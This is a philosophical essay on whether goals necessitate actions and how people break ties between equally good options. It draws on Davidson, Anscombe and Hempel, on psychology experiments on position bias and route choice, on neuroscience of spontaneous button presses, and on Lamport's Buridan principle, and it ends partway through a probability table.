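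Thomas Hobbes got a firmer guarantee by defining the will as the last appetite before an action. The will then always produces an action, because an appetite that doesn't lead to one doesn't count as the will. Keil (2001), in *How Do We Ever Get Up?*, calls this a desperate move. It wouldn't help the walker's friend, who couldn't tell which of the walker's appetites was the last until the walker had acted. Malcolm avoids the same fault by ruling that the man's failure to climb can't be one of the countervailing factors.

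### Reasons as causes

Some philosophers inferred from this connection in meaning that an intention can't cause the action. They relied on David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect are distinct, and that neither follows logically from the other. They argued that if part of the meaning of "intend" is that people do what they intend when nothing hinders them, then intention and action aren't distinct enough for one to cause the other. Philosophers call this the logical connection argument.

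The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied that the argument confuses events with descriptions of them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but the fire still had a cause, perhaps a short circuit. *The Logic of Intending and Predicting* (Botting 2017) gives a similar answer in terms of intentions. What the walker intends, to cross the bridge, is logically related to a kind of action, crossing the bridge, while her having that intention this evening is causally related to her particular walk across it. Since the two relations hold between different things, the logical one doesn't rule out the causal one. This seems right, and even Malcolm allowed that a man's aim of getting his hat can be called a cause of his climbing, if "cause" covers whatever helps to explain it.

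Davidson held that reasons are causes. In his 1970 essay *Mental Events*, he also held that mental events cause physical ones, that any two events related as cause and effect fall under a strict deterministic law, and that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. These claims look inconsistent. If the walker's decision to go home causes her legs to move, a strict law must cover the two events, yet there are no strict laws about decisions.

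Davidson's solution was that a single event can have both a mental and a physical description. Her decision is also an event in her brain, and the strict law applies to it under its physical description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* explains that the law doesn't have to use the same words we use to pick out the cause. Suppose someone says that the thing her neighbour complained about cracked her wall. No law of physics mentions neighbours or complaints, but if the thing was a passing lorry, physics may well explain the crack.

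In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation* (2007), Stoutland explains why Davidson thinks there can't be strict laws about decisions. When we work out what a person believes and wants, we assume she is rational. If the walker turns away from the bridge, her friend will suppose that she has remembered some shopping, not that she is trying to get home by walking in the wrong direction. We revise our view of someone's mind to keep her rational, and we have to drop any generalisation about minds that gets in the way, which we couldn't do if the generalisation were strict.

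Keil agrees that no mental state is enough by itself to ensure an action. He quotes William James's account of trying to get up on a freezing morning in a room without a fire. James tells himself he must get up, resolves to do it, and stays where he is. A little later he finds he has got up without any further decision. He had resolved to get up some time before he did, so the resolution can't have been enough by itself to produce the action. Keil still thinks an intention can cause an action, since it may be true that the person would not have acted without it. He also denies that only mental causes are insufficient by themselves, because something can interfere with any cause.

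### Causes that do not necessitate

Davidson still assumed that there is a strict law behind every case of causation. Anscombe (2002) rejects this assumption in *Causality and determination*, a lecture she first published in 1971. She argues that philosophers have confused causing something with making it inevitable. On her account, an effect derives from its cause, as a child derives from its parents. The fact that one thing came from another doesn't imply that it had to, or that similar things always do.

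Her everyday example is an infectious disease. A man who falls ill after a single contact with a sufferer knows where he caught it. If he had asked a doctor after the contact whether he would fall ill, the doctor could probably have told him only that he might. So we often know the cause of something without knowing any law that made it inevitable, and tracing an effect to its cause is usually easier than predicting the effect from the cause.

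One could object that the doctor is simply ignorant of the details of the man's body, and that a law covering them all would have determined the outcome. Anscombe accepts that the example can't rule out such a law, but points out that we understand the word "cause" without knowing whether one exists. She also borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman that is harder to attribute to ignorance. Someone connects a bomb to a Geiger counter and places radioactive material nearby. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines in advance whether the counter will reach the reading that sets off the bomb. If the bomb explodes, the material and the wiring caused the explosion, although they didn't make it inevitable.

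Anscombe doesn't deny that some causes necessitate their effects, but she claims that we have to find out which ones do. If Anscombe is right, the fact that something caused the walker to take a certain route doesn't by itself show that she had to take it, even in the sense of "must" that comes from laws.

### How a requirement differs from a deterministic law

The two kinds of necessity have different grounds. The walker's goal requires her to cross because of what it is to intend something and to believe that only one course of action will achieve it. The friend can work this out without knowing anything about her nervous system. Nobody could work out a deterministic law this way, because whether such laws exist is a question about nature.

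Suppose that she doesn't cross. She may have changed her mind, forgotten what she was doing, or met a locked gate. If none of these happened and she simply failed to do what she knew her plan required, she is at fault. Her staying on this side doesn't refute the requirement in any of these cases, just as a speeding driver doesn't refute the speed limit. But suppose that a supposedly deterministic law implies, given the complete state of things, that a planet will follow a certain path. If the planet strays from that path, the law is false and the planet isn't at fault.

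In practice, scientists don't give up a law so quickly, because they rarely know the complete state of anything. When nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus was off its predicted course, some kept Newton's laws and calculated where an unknown planet could be pulling on it, which led to the discovery of Neptune. This resembles the friend's search for a forgotten errand. But if the astronomers had listed every relevant body correctly and Uranus had still been off course, they would have had to conclude that the law was wrong, whereas the friend can always blame the walker instead.

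Further facts can also cancel a requirement. If she hears that the bridge is unsafe, or her sister offers her a bed for the night, she may reasonably give up her plan. The friend's premises were true when he stated them, but he now has to add to them. Adding facts to a complete state cannot cancel the result of a deterministic law, because a complete state already includes every fact that could make a difference.

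Ordinary causal knowledge is closer to a requirement here. Anscombe says we should understand a statement of a substance's ignition temperature to mean that if a sample doesn't catch fire at that temperature, something must have prevented it, not that every sample always catches fire. So the possibility of cancellation distinguishes goals from deterministic laws applied to complete states, but not from the rough causal generalisations that people use every day.

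Finally, a goal requires only a kind of action. The walker has to cross the bridge, but her goal doesn't settle which pavement she uses, how fast she walks or which foot she puts on the bridge first. Many laws are general too. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim suggests that necessary and sufficient conditions apply primarily to properties and kinds of event, and to particular events only because of the kinds they belong to. But if the laws are deterministic, the complete physical state of the walker and her surroundings is detailed enough to allow only one exact crossing, down to the position of each foot.

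### One bridge and two

The city now builds a second bridge. The north and south bridges are equally far from the walker's office and equally far from her home, and she knows this and doesn't care which she uses. When there was only one bridge, von Wright's second premise was true of it, because she thought she couldn't get home without crossing it. The premise is now false of each bridge, because she knows the other would also take her home. She still thinks she can't get home without crossing one of them, so the friend can conclude only that she will set about crossing the north bridge or the south bridge.

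Malcolm's principle has the same limit. It applies to behaviour that the agent believes she needs for her goal, and she doesn't believe she needs to take the north bridge. She could take the south one with no countervailing factors, and no one would have reason to doubt that she wanted to get home.

We can check what her goal requires by asking what would count as a mistake. She can take either bridge without making a mistake, so her goal doesn't require one bridge rather than the other. But if she still wants to get home and takes neither, she has made a mistake, so her goal does require her to cross by one of the two.

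She can meet this requirement only by doing something it doesn't demand, because she has to cross by a particular bridge and the requirement doesn't specify which. This may seem odd, but it was already true when there was one bridge, since she had to use either the left pavement or the right and her goal didn't require either one.

She can still choose her bridge by reasoning. Small reports that Anscombe did not think practical reasoning has to start from something the agent can't do without. A farmer who wants a Jersey cow may reason that the Hereford market has good ones and go there, even though other markets may sell them too. On this account, practical reasoning is valid if the action would be good given that the end is good and the premises are true. So the walker reasons validly if she thinks "the north bridge goes to my side of the river, so I'll take that", and she would also reason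 validly if she thought the same about the south bridge.

True premises can support two actions that she can't both perform, but they can't validly lead her friend to two contradictory predictions. So even if he follows every step of her reasoning for taking the north bridge, he can't use it to prove that she will.

What her goal requires can become more specific. If the police close the south bridge and she knows it, her goal requires her to take the north one. Similarly, once she is halfway over the north bridge, turning back would make her journey longer, so she has to carry on if she wants to get home as quickly as she can. But this second requirement arises only because she has already picked the north bridge, so it can't explain why she picked it.

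Suppose also that physics is deterministic, and that the laws, together with her complete physical state and surroundings this afternoon, allow her to cross only by the north bridge. Then "she must cross by the north bridge" is true if "must" refers to the laws and false if it refers to her goal.

### Is it a law that rational people do what they think best?

Hempel would have objected to the claim that no law connects the walker's goal to her action. Hatziioannou (1997), in *The Role of Causes in Action Explanations*, describes how Hempel fitted actions into the covering-law model. The premises are that a person was in a certain kind of situation, which includes her beliefs and wants, that she was a rational agent, and that any rational agent in such a situation will do a certain thing. It follows that she did it. Hempel regarded the last premise as an empirical law about how rational agents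 are disposed to behave. If he was right, the friend relies on a law of nature when he predicts that she will cross the single bridge.

The Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland made a similar case in 1970, in *The Logical Character of Action-Explanations*. He tried to state the law that everyday explanations of action assume. Roughly, a person performs an action if she wants something, believes the action would bring it about, sees no other way of getting it that she likes as much or more, has no stronger conflicting want, and knows how to perform the action and is able to.

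William Dray, a philosopher of history, objected that historians explain actions well without laws. They try to show that what someone did made sense, given her aims and beliefs. Any added law would probably be empty or apply to very few cases, so it wouldn't improve the explanation. Hempel answered that Dray's kind of explanation shows why an action was reasonable but not why the person actually did it. That is a good point, since people often fail to do reasonable things, but it doesn't show that the explanation needs a law. According to Davidson, Dray's account lacks a causal link between the person's reasons and her action, and an explanation can mention such a link without stating the law behind it.

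Malcolm replies instead that the principle isn't empirical, because nobody would count anything as evidence against it. If a person doesn't do what she supposedly wants, we revise our view of what she wants or believes, or look for something that stopped her. Botting discusses an answer by the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord. Scientists learned by observation that magnets attract iron. But if they now found a lump of metal that didn't attract iron but was like a magnet in every other way, they would say that it wasn't a magnet, not that they had refuted a law. In the same way, "people act on their wants" could be an empirical discovery so well established that it now helps to define "want".

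The magnet example shows that a principle may have begun as an empirical discovery even if people now refuse to count anything as a counterexample to it, but it doesn't show that the principle about wants began that way. People could recognise a magnet by other signs, so we can say what they would have observed if the law had been false. To say the same about wants, we would need a way to recognise them apart from what people do about them. Botting thinks we have one, since people also reveal their wants through their words and expressions, and this gives Hempel some support. But when someone's words and actions conflict, we usually trust her actions, as Malcolm would expect.

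Whether the generalisation "rational agents do what they think best" is empirical depends on what "rational" means. If it means doing what one thinks best, the generalisation is trivially true, and the empirical question is whether the walker is rational tonight. If it means being sober and good at reasoning, the generalisation is empirical but probably has exceptions, because clever and sober people sometimes act against their own judgement.

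Von Wright's side of the dispute also faces an objection. *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990) argues that his practical inference is a causal principle and works as a law, though he insisted that it doesn't. If this is right, he didn't escape the covering-law model as completely as he thought, and "non-nomic" would be the wrong term for the link between having a goal and acting on it. The term could still fit the link between a goal and the action it requires, because an empirical law could at most establish that people generally do what their goals require, not that their goals require it.

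The dispute also doesn't affect the example of the two bridges. Churchland's law applies to an action only if the agent believes she has no other way of getting what she wants that she likes as much. The walker likes both bridges equally, so the law doesn't imply which one she will take. It does apply to crossing by one of them, since she likes that better than any alternative. Hempel could add a law that everyone in her situation takes the north bridge, but that law would have to be true, and it wouldn't follow from her being rational.

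### Lacking a reason and lacking a cause

The walker's goal doesn't require her to take the north bridge, but something else might still make her take it. The sunlight on the pavement or the sound of a busker near the bridge might draw her that way without her noticing. Her indifference is no evidence either way about whether her physical state and the laws of nature made that crossing inevitable.

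One of Malcolm's arguments might seem to undermine this, because he doubted that an action could have both a complete physical explanation and a complete explanation in terms of goals. He reasoned that if chemical and electrical processes in the hat owner's body fully account for his movements up the ladder, the man would have made the same movements even if he hadn't wanted his hat, so his wanting it explains nothing. The claim about what the man would have done is the weak step, because the processes may be enough to produce the movements, but perhaps they would not have occurred if he hadn't wanted the hat. The obvious way to defend this possibility is to identify the want with a brain state, which Malcolm considered and rejected as meaningless. But in a postscript to the article, he admitted that he wasn't entirely convinced by his own position and didn't think he had proved it.

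Malcolm argued that if an action has a complete physical cause, the agent's reasons don't explain it. Even if he was right, we can't infer from the tie between the walker's two bridges that her crossing had no physical cause, because he did not argue that a choice left open by reasons is also left open by physical causes. On his view, discovering a complete physical cause would cast doubt on the claim that she crossed because she wanted to get home. The doubt would be just as strong if there were only one bridge and her reasons favored crossing it over everything else.

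To find out whether the busker affects her route, her friend would have to compare evenings when the busker plays with evenings when he doesn't. Suppose she takes the north bridge on nine in ten evenings when he plays and on five in ten when he doesn't, and nothing else explains the difference. Then the music is very probably one of the causes of her going north, even though her goal doesn't require her to go that way and she goes south on one in ten of the evenings when she hears the same music.

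## What settles a tie in people

If a busker draws the walker north without her noticing, his music is a tie-breaker, not one of her reasons. Psychologists look for tie-breakers by giving people options that are alike in every way that should matter and recording which ones they take. A predictor who knows about a tie-breaker should do better than blind guessing, which is right 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. It also matters whether the options really were tied for the people in the experiment, which researchers often assume.

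### Four pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani give the results, from a later paper, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*. The pairs were chosen by 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people, from left to right. Someone who always bet on the right-most pair would have been correct 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. With so few participants, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower, and a later replication had mixed results.

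When the interviewers asked people to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people often explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing what did. They admit that some participants may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. They also found the position effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

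This may not have been a case of picking. The interviewer asked which pair was best, so a woman who named the right-most pair may have come to believe it was better. If so, the pair's position affected her belief, and that belief gave her a reason to prefer it. Someone who knew only her beliefs and goals could have predicted her answer once she had formed that belief, but not before.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment doesn't show that people are bad at introspecting on their decisions. According to the article, researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and have mistaken reasoning and remembering for introspection. That may be a fair defence of introspection, but a predictor can still use the position of the stockings whether or not the participant could have noticed its effect.

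A lesser-known experiment by Nisbett and Wilson comes closer to a tie. They had 81 students memorise pairs of words and later asked them to name any detergent. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when asked to explain an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. A predictor who knew which pairs a student had memorised would do considerably better, but would still usually be wrong.

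### Shelves and chopsticks

In *Choices from Identical Options* (1995), the psychologist Nicholas Christenfeld reported that shoppers in California tended to take products from the middle of the shelf. When a product filled three rows side by side, 52% of the items taken came from the middle row, compared with 33% for an even spread. When it filled four rows, 71% came from the middle two, compared with 50%. People also avoided the end stalls in a public toilet and the end boxes on a questionnaire.

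Nakajima and colleagues repeated the supermarket study in three Japanese shops. They counted gaps on the shelves, as Christenfeld had, but found that shoppers took slightly more from the right. In a university cafeteria, they photographed three bins of disposable chopsticks on five days and had 13 students estimate how many pairs remained in each. Customers took about 46% of the chopsticks from the right-hand bin.

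The researchers can't explain why their results differ from Christenfeld's, but they suspect that the right-side bias comes mostly from which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, Nakajima and two other colleagues asked people to take items from shelves in a mock shop, where each shelf held four identical objects in a row. Each participant wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, supposedly for monitoring, which led them to use the other hand without thinking about it. People who used their right hand took the right-most object 62% of the time, and those who used their left hand took the left-most object 63% of the time.

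| Setting | Favoured position | Share of items taken | Share if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| California supermarkets, three rows (Christenfeld) | Middle | 52% | 33% |
| California supermarkets, four rows (Christenfeld) | Middle two together | 71% | 50% |
| Japanese supermarkets, two rows (Nakajima and colleagues) | Right | 54% | 50% |
| Japanese supermarkets, three rows (Nakajima and colleagues) | Right | 36% | 33% |
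| Japanese supermarkets, four rows (Nakajima and colleagues) | Right-most | 29% | 25% |
| Cafeteria chopsticks, three bins (Nakajima and colleagues) | Right | 46% | 33% |
| Mock shop, right hand, four objects | Right-most | 62% | 25% |
| Mock shop, left hand, four objects | Left-most | 63% | 25% |

In the mock shop, a predictor can be much more accurate if he knows which hand a shopper is using. If half the shoppers use each hand and he doesn't know which, his best guess is the left-most object, which is right about 35% of the time. If he knows the hand, he can be right more than 60% of the time, even though he has learned nothing about which pair of scissors she prefers.

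One could object that these were near ties, like Weatherson's line of ten-dollar notes, because the nearest object takes slightly less effort to reach. The experiment can't show whether the shoppers minded reaching those few extra centimetres. A very small reward for taking the far object, like the walker's coin, could test this, but it would miss any preference too weak to outweigh the reward.

### Why the favoured position changes

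The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tried to make sense of such findings in a 2015 review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*. She had once believed that people nearly always favour the middle. She recalls in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?* (2019) that she changed her mind when a student found that diners were slightly more likely to order a dish when it was listed at the beginning or end of a menu than when it was in the middle.

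Her explanation is that people have to read a menu one item at a time, and tend to remember the first and last items best. This doesn't apply to a shelf of identical cereal boxes, because people can see at a glance that they are all the same. The middle boxes on a shelf get more visual attention and are often easier to reach. Unlike identical boxes, dishes on a menu are usually not tied, because diners care which one they get. Position on a menu may therefore only decide a near tie, or draw diners' attention to a dish they like.

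Other people's choices can also matter. According to the review described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*, someone who wants to coordinate with a stranger tends to choose a conspicuous position, such as the first. Someone who sets a multiple-choice test wants to hide the right answer, so conspicuous positions are bad places for it.

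*Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, a reply to Bar-Hillel, disputes the part about reaching and lists several rival explanations. People may look at the middle more, find it mentally easier to select, or assume that the best items are there. The British Psychological Society reports an experiment in which people chose from five pairs of identical white socks pinned one above another on a board, and again favoured the middle pair. In a related test with five items in a row, people chose the middle one about 23% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, a difference that would help a predictor very little.

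If attention breaks ties, a predictor could do better by watching the person's eyes than by learning where the objects are. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* describes a model in which a person repeatedly compares pairs of options, and an option gains evidence each time it wins. Equally valuable options are equally likely to win a comparison. But the person looks at the central option more and so compares it more often. It therefore gains evidence faster, which can lead her to choose it.

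The wording of a question may also bias the choice. *Heads or tails?* reports that when people imagine a series of coin tosses, about 80% start with heads. The obvious explanation is that the phrase "heads or tails" puts heads first, and small changes to the experiment can reverse the bias. So if the walker imagines a coin toss instead of making one, her friend can predict the result quite well, provided he knows the wording of the question.

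These findings don't yet provide a general rule for predicting people's choices. Bar-Hillel's account suggests that shoppers will prefer the middle of a supermarket shelf, but the Japanese shoppers favoured the right. A predictor would do better to observe people in the setting he is interested in than to rely on a general rule about shelf position.

### Routes of equal length

Three of Christenfeld's six studies tested choices like the walker's. People solved mazes, planned routes on maps or walked around a campus, choosing among routes of the same length with the same number of turns. They tended to avoid the middle routes, and overall they preferred the last route available.

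*The initial segment strategy* (Bailenson, Shum and Uttal, 2000) describes an earlier study in which routes differed only in how far people could go before they had to turn. On the way out, people preferred the route that let them put off turning for longest. On the way back, they preferred a different route, which now let them do the same. Someone who saw only the outward journeys might have concluded that these people liked a particular street.

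Bailenson and colleagues suspected that people pay too much attention to the start of a route. They gave 23 students maps with two routes between the same buildings. One route was the other rotated 180 degrees, so both had the same length and number of turns, but one began with a straight stretch and the other ended with it. The students chose the route that began straight 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Students often switched routes when the researchers swapped the start and destination.

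This is closer to a tie than a choice where one route has fewer turns. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 20 students chose a route with a single turn over an equally long one with more turns 80% of the time. They may dislike turning, which would be a reason to prefer that route. A student who likes straight beginnings could also have a reason, if she wants to postpone the awkward part. But she gets the same route either way, and many people would probably be surprised that they care about the order.

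Only two of the walker's 70 shortest routes have a single turn, four blocks east and then four north, or the reverse. They also begin with the longest straight stretches. If she resembles the students, her friend should expect her to take one of them much more often than the 2 times in 70 that random choice would produce. He still has no basis here for predicting which one, since the students showed no clear preference for left or right.

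### Different answers to the same question

Despite the effects of position and habit, people may not have a fixed way of breaking ties that a predictor could learn once. The evidence comes from an experiment by the economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017), *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They asked people to choose between lotteries and repeated some of the questions. In one part, they asked each question three times in a row, after telling participants they would. A large majority still gave different answers to at least one question. The participants could hardly have forgotten their previous answers or learned anything new about the lotteries between repetitions.

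People changed their answers mostly when neither lottery was clearly better. The lotteries may have been tied, but the participants may instead have found them hard to compare or wanted to spread their answers. Some paid a small fee to let a coin decide, which makes sense if they preferred a mixture to either lottery alone. Someone with that preference could be choosing, in the narrow sense, to vary her answers, even though each answer is hard to predict.

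People who try to vary their choices aren't very good at it. In the 1950s, two engineers at Bell Laboratories, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, built machines that played a guessing game against visitors. The visitor picked one of two options, such as left or right, and the machine guessed which. Shannon's version recorded only whether the visitor had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether he had switched in between, which gives eight situations. If he had done the same thing the last two times he was in the current situation, the machine predicted that he would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

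Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or about 53%, which chance would very rarely produce over so many rounds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a program that predicted which of two keys a person would press next, based on which key they had usually pressed after the same sequence of five presses. He reported that it was right about 70% of the time, though this was an informal demonstration.

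Left and right are usually tied for a person playing such a game, except that she wants to be unpredictable. This gives her a reason to avoid patterns, but she still falls into them. Someone picking a soup tin has no such reason, so her habits might be even easier to learn. But she picks tins far less often than visitors pressed buttons, and a predictor needs many records of the same person to find her patterns.

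### Reading a button press from the brain

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people, measuring changes in blood flow. Each participant watched a stream of letters and, whenever she felt the urge, pressed a button with her left or right index finger. She then reported which letter had been on the screen when she decided. The researchers trained a program to find patterns of brain activity that tended to come before left or right presses, then tested it on presses left out of the training.

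The program could use activity in one region at the front of the brain to predict whether participants would choose left or right up to seven seconds before they said they had decided. Its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. The brain activity may have begun even earlier, because blood flow responds slowly.

The 60% accuracy shows that the brain activity carried some information about the coming press, but not whether the participants had already decided. If a person leans slightly left for a few seconds but often ends up going right, a program that detects the lean will still do better than chance. The participants may also have already decided in the cases the program got wrong. The scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain huge numbers of nerve cells, so it could miss activity that had already settled the press.

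Perhaps the scans picked up traces of the person's earlier presses, or of a plan to alternate. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska (2012) studied presses of this kind without a scanner and found that a program could predict a press from the person's previous responses about as well as Soon's program had from brain activity. A predictor could still use the brain signal, but he could get similar results from a written record of earlier presses.

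The task was very like a tie, because nothing depended on which button a participant pressed. But participants had been instructed to act spontaneously, and the researchers had selected people who pressed both buttons about equally often. Someone who wants to seem spontaneous may have a reason to press left after several presses on the right.

### Noise that builds up to a threshold

Researchers had known since the 1960s that the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage at the scalp, begins a second or more before a spontaneous movement. Many thought it showed that the brain starts preparing the movement long before the person is aware of deciding. Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) offered another explanation in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*.

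Their model follows a single quantity, x, which stands for activity that leads towards the movement. In each short time step Δt, it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, which reflects the fact that the participant has agreed to move at some point. The number k is the leak, which drains x faster the higher it gets. The last term is noise: ξ is a fresh random number at each step, as likely to be positive as negative, and c sets the size of its effect. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. The model works as follows:

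1. Without noise, x would rise until the leak cancelled the push, which happens at x = I/k. Schurger and colleagues used I = 0.11 and k = 0.5, so x would level off at 0.22. Their threshold was about 0.30, so the person would never move.
2. With noise, x wanders up and down around 0.22. Sooner or later a run of upward kicks carries it past 0.30, and the person moves.
3. The researchers line up many such runs at the moment of crossing and average what came before. Since x changes gradually, it was usually above its resting level shortly before it crossed. The average therefore rises slowly towards the threshold, much like the readiness potential.

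On this account, the slow rise appears because researchers look back only from moments when the person moved, so it isn't evidence of an early decision. At many other moments, x starts to rise and then falls back, but nobody lines those up.

Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by asking people who were waiting to make a spontaneous movement to move as quickly as possible when they heard a click. If the model is right, people should respond fastest to clicks that happen to arrive when x is already near the threshold. The recordings fitted this prediction. A slow drift in voltage came before the clicks that got the fastest responses, although participants could not have known when a click was coming.

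The model covers when a person moves, not which of two buttons she presses. One could extend it by giving each button its own quantity, pushing both equally, and having her press the button whose quantity reaches the threshold first. Noise would then break the tie. An observer who could see which quantity was ahead would predict the press better than chance, and better still if he waited. But with k = 0.5 per second, an early lead shrinks on average by 97% in seven seconds, so this simple extension would not easily explain a signal as early as the one Soon found. A slower influence, such as the person's previous presses, seems a better explanation.

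"Noise" here means variation that the model doesn't explain. It may have ordinary physical causes, in which case someone who knew enough about the brain could predict it. The model's success therefore doesn't support the idea that something outside the laws of physics settles ties.

### Presses that matter and presses that don't

Most experiments of this kind ask people to do something trivial, so they may not show how people make important decisions. Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared trivial and important decisions directly in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Their 18 participants first rated many charities and then saw them in pairs. In the deliberate condition, pressing a button could send $1,000 to the chosen charity and nothing to the other. In the arbitrary condition, both charities would get $500 whichever button the participant pressed.

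The readiness potential appeared before arbitrary presses but was absent or nearly absent before deliberate ones. Maoz and colleagues explain this with a model in which the values of the charities drive deliberate decisions, while noise has much more influence on arbitrary ones. We may therefore learn little from the readiness potential about decisions that people make for reasons. The arbitrary condition is the right one for studying ties, because the outcome was the same for either button, and a participant had a reason to press one only if she liked the idea of pressing for her favourite.

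The friend can therefore know all the walker's reasons and still improve his forecast by learning which hand she uses, where she is looking, what she did the last few times, or perhaps her brain activity. Leibniz was right to expect small influences that people don't notice. But in the experiments outside the mock shop, forecasts based on even a good tie-breaker were often wrong in a third of cases or more. These figures are also averages over groups, so a rule that works for most people may fail badly for the person he wants to predict.

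### Buridan's principle

All these predictions assume that the person takes one of the options. She might take a long time to choose, and the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that no limit on that time can be guaranteed. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) starts by treating the donkey as a physical mechanism that stands somewhere on a line between two bales of hay.

A donkey starts somewhere on the line between two bales, one at position 0 and the other at position 1. If it starts at either bale, it stays there and eats. Suppose also that its position after an hour depends continuously on where it starts, meaning we can make the change in the result as small as we like by making the change in the start small enough. Then, as the starting position varies from 0 to 1, the position after an hour must pass through every value in between. So there are starting positions from which the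 donkey is still between the bales after an hour. The same argument works for any length of time, including long enough to starve.

The general principle is that no device can be sure of turning a continuous input into one of several separate decisions within a fixed time. The argument assumes that the device behaves continuously, but doesn't otherwise depend on how it works. That assumption is open to question, and Lamport doesn't claim to have proved it. But it follows from the mathematics of many physical systems, and physicists have generally expected a good theory to satisfy it.

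Giving the donkey a rule, such as "if you can't decide within a minute, go left", doesn't remove the difficulty, though people who hear the argument often suggest it. The donkey still has to decide whether it has failed to decide. It may be drifting very slowly towards the right-hand bale as the minute ends, and whether that counts as a decision is again a yes-or-no question about a continuous quantity.

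A walker can avoid getting stuck by following a rule that ignores the input. If she always goes east first, she has nothing to decide. But she wouldn't want to follow that rule when east is plainly longer. If she follows it only when the routes are about equal, she first has to judge whether they are equal enough, and she can get stuck on that judgement too.

Lamport agrees that noise makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose, just as tiny vibrations make it impossible to keep a ball balanced on a knife edge. But the donkey can still starve by accident, because a vibration can also push a falling ball back towards the edge. For any fixed pattern of vibrations, the ball's later position still depends continuously on where it starts. The original argument therefore applies, and from some starting positions the ball won't have fallen to either side by the deadline. A different pattern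 changes which positions these are but doesn't eliminate them.

Quantum mechanics makes the matter less certain, because some measurements seem to give one of two results with nothing in between. Lamport analyses a device meant to exploit this using the spin of an electron, and finds that the electron has a small chance of passing between the two detectors. He admits he has no general argument that every such device must fail.

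Computers provide the best evidence that the problem is real. A computer has to check whether a device such as a keyboard has sent it a signal. If the signal arrives just as the computer checks, the voltage may be halfway between the levels that stand for 0 and 1. It usually makes no difference whether the computer responds now or one instruction later, so the two options are effectively tied. But if the circuit doesn't settle in time, some parts may treat the voltage as 0 and others as 1, and the machine can fail. Engineers overlooked this for years because they didn't believe their circuits could produce anything between 0 and 1.

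Engineers now deal with an undecided circuit by allowing it more time to settle. In a well-designed circuit, the chance that it is still undecided falls exponentially over time. If that chance halves every nanosecond, waiting another 30 nanoseconds makes failure about a billion times less likely (2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion), though still possible. The other solution is to let the computer wait until the circuit has settled. This removes the error, but the computer is no longer guaranteed to finish on time.

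The evidence about people is thinner. Lamport describes a driver who reaches a railway crossing when he might just have time to cross before the train. He could safely wait or go, but he may start, hesitate and end up on the track. No one knows whether this has ever caused an accident, and investigators who have never heard of the problem are unlikely to look for it. In his notes on *Buridan’s Principle*, Lamport also recalls a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal options. The paper's formula implied that the time would grow without limit as the options became equal. The data fitted the formula perfectly, but the curve drawn in the paper had a maximum, and the paper didn't mention the discrepancy.

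No experiment could show that a decision may take unlimited time, since a donkey that hasn't moved in a week might still move within a year. In practice, a decision may occasionally take far longer than usual. Lamport reports that a cleverly designed test can make a circuit that normally settles within a microsecond hang for several milliseconds. The walker will almost certainly set off within a few seconds. But if her friend has to predict what she will have done by noon, his list should include the possibility that she is still standing at the kerb, as well as her shortest routes.

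## Assigning probabilities to tied options

If the friend ignores the small chance that the walker never leaves the kerb, he knows that the probabilities of her 70 shortest routes add up to 1, but not what each probability is. Her reasons are consistent with any such probabilities, including a probability of 1 for a single route. If she has slipped into a habit of going four blocks east and then four north, he can be nearly certain of her route. She is still indifferent, because she would happily take any other route if offered a coin.

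She can value all the routes equally and still be more likely to take some than others, so her indifference doesn't imply that each has a probability of 1/70. The right-handed shoppers, for example, took the right-most of four identical objects 62% of the time.

The friend might have a different argument for 1/70. If he knows nothing about her habits, he has no more reason to expect one route than another, so he may think he should give them all the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, which refers to his lack of evidence favoring any route, not to her preferences. It may be a sensible starting point when he knows nothing else, but the answer depends on whether he counts whole routes or single turns as the possibilities.

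### Equal routes or equal turns

Suppose the walker tosses a fair coin at each corner where both directions remain open, going east on heads and north on tails. Once she has gone four blocks in one direction, she walks straight to her destination. To go east four times and then north, she needs four heads in a row, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. A route that alternates between east and north takes seven tosses, so its probability is (1/2)⁷ = 1/128.

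| Tosses needed | Number of routes | Probability of each route with the coin | Probability of the whole group with the coin | Probability of the whole group if all 70 routes are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/16 | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 1/32 | 25% | 11.4% |
| 6 | 20 | 1/64 | 31.25% | 28.6% |
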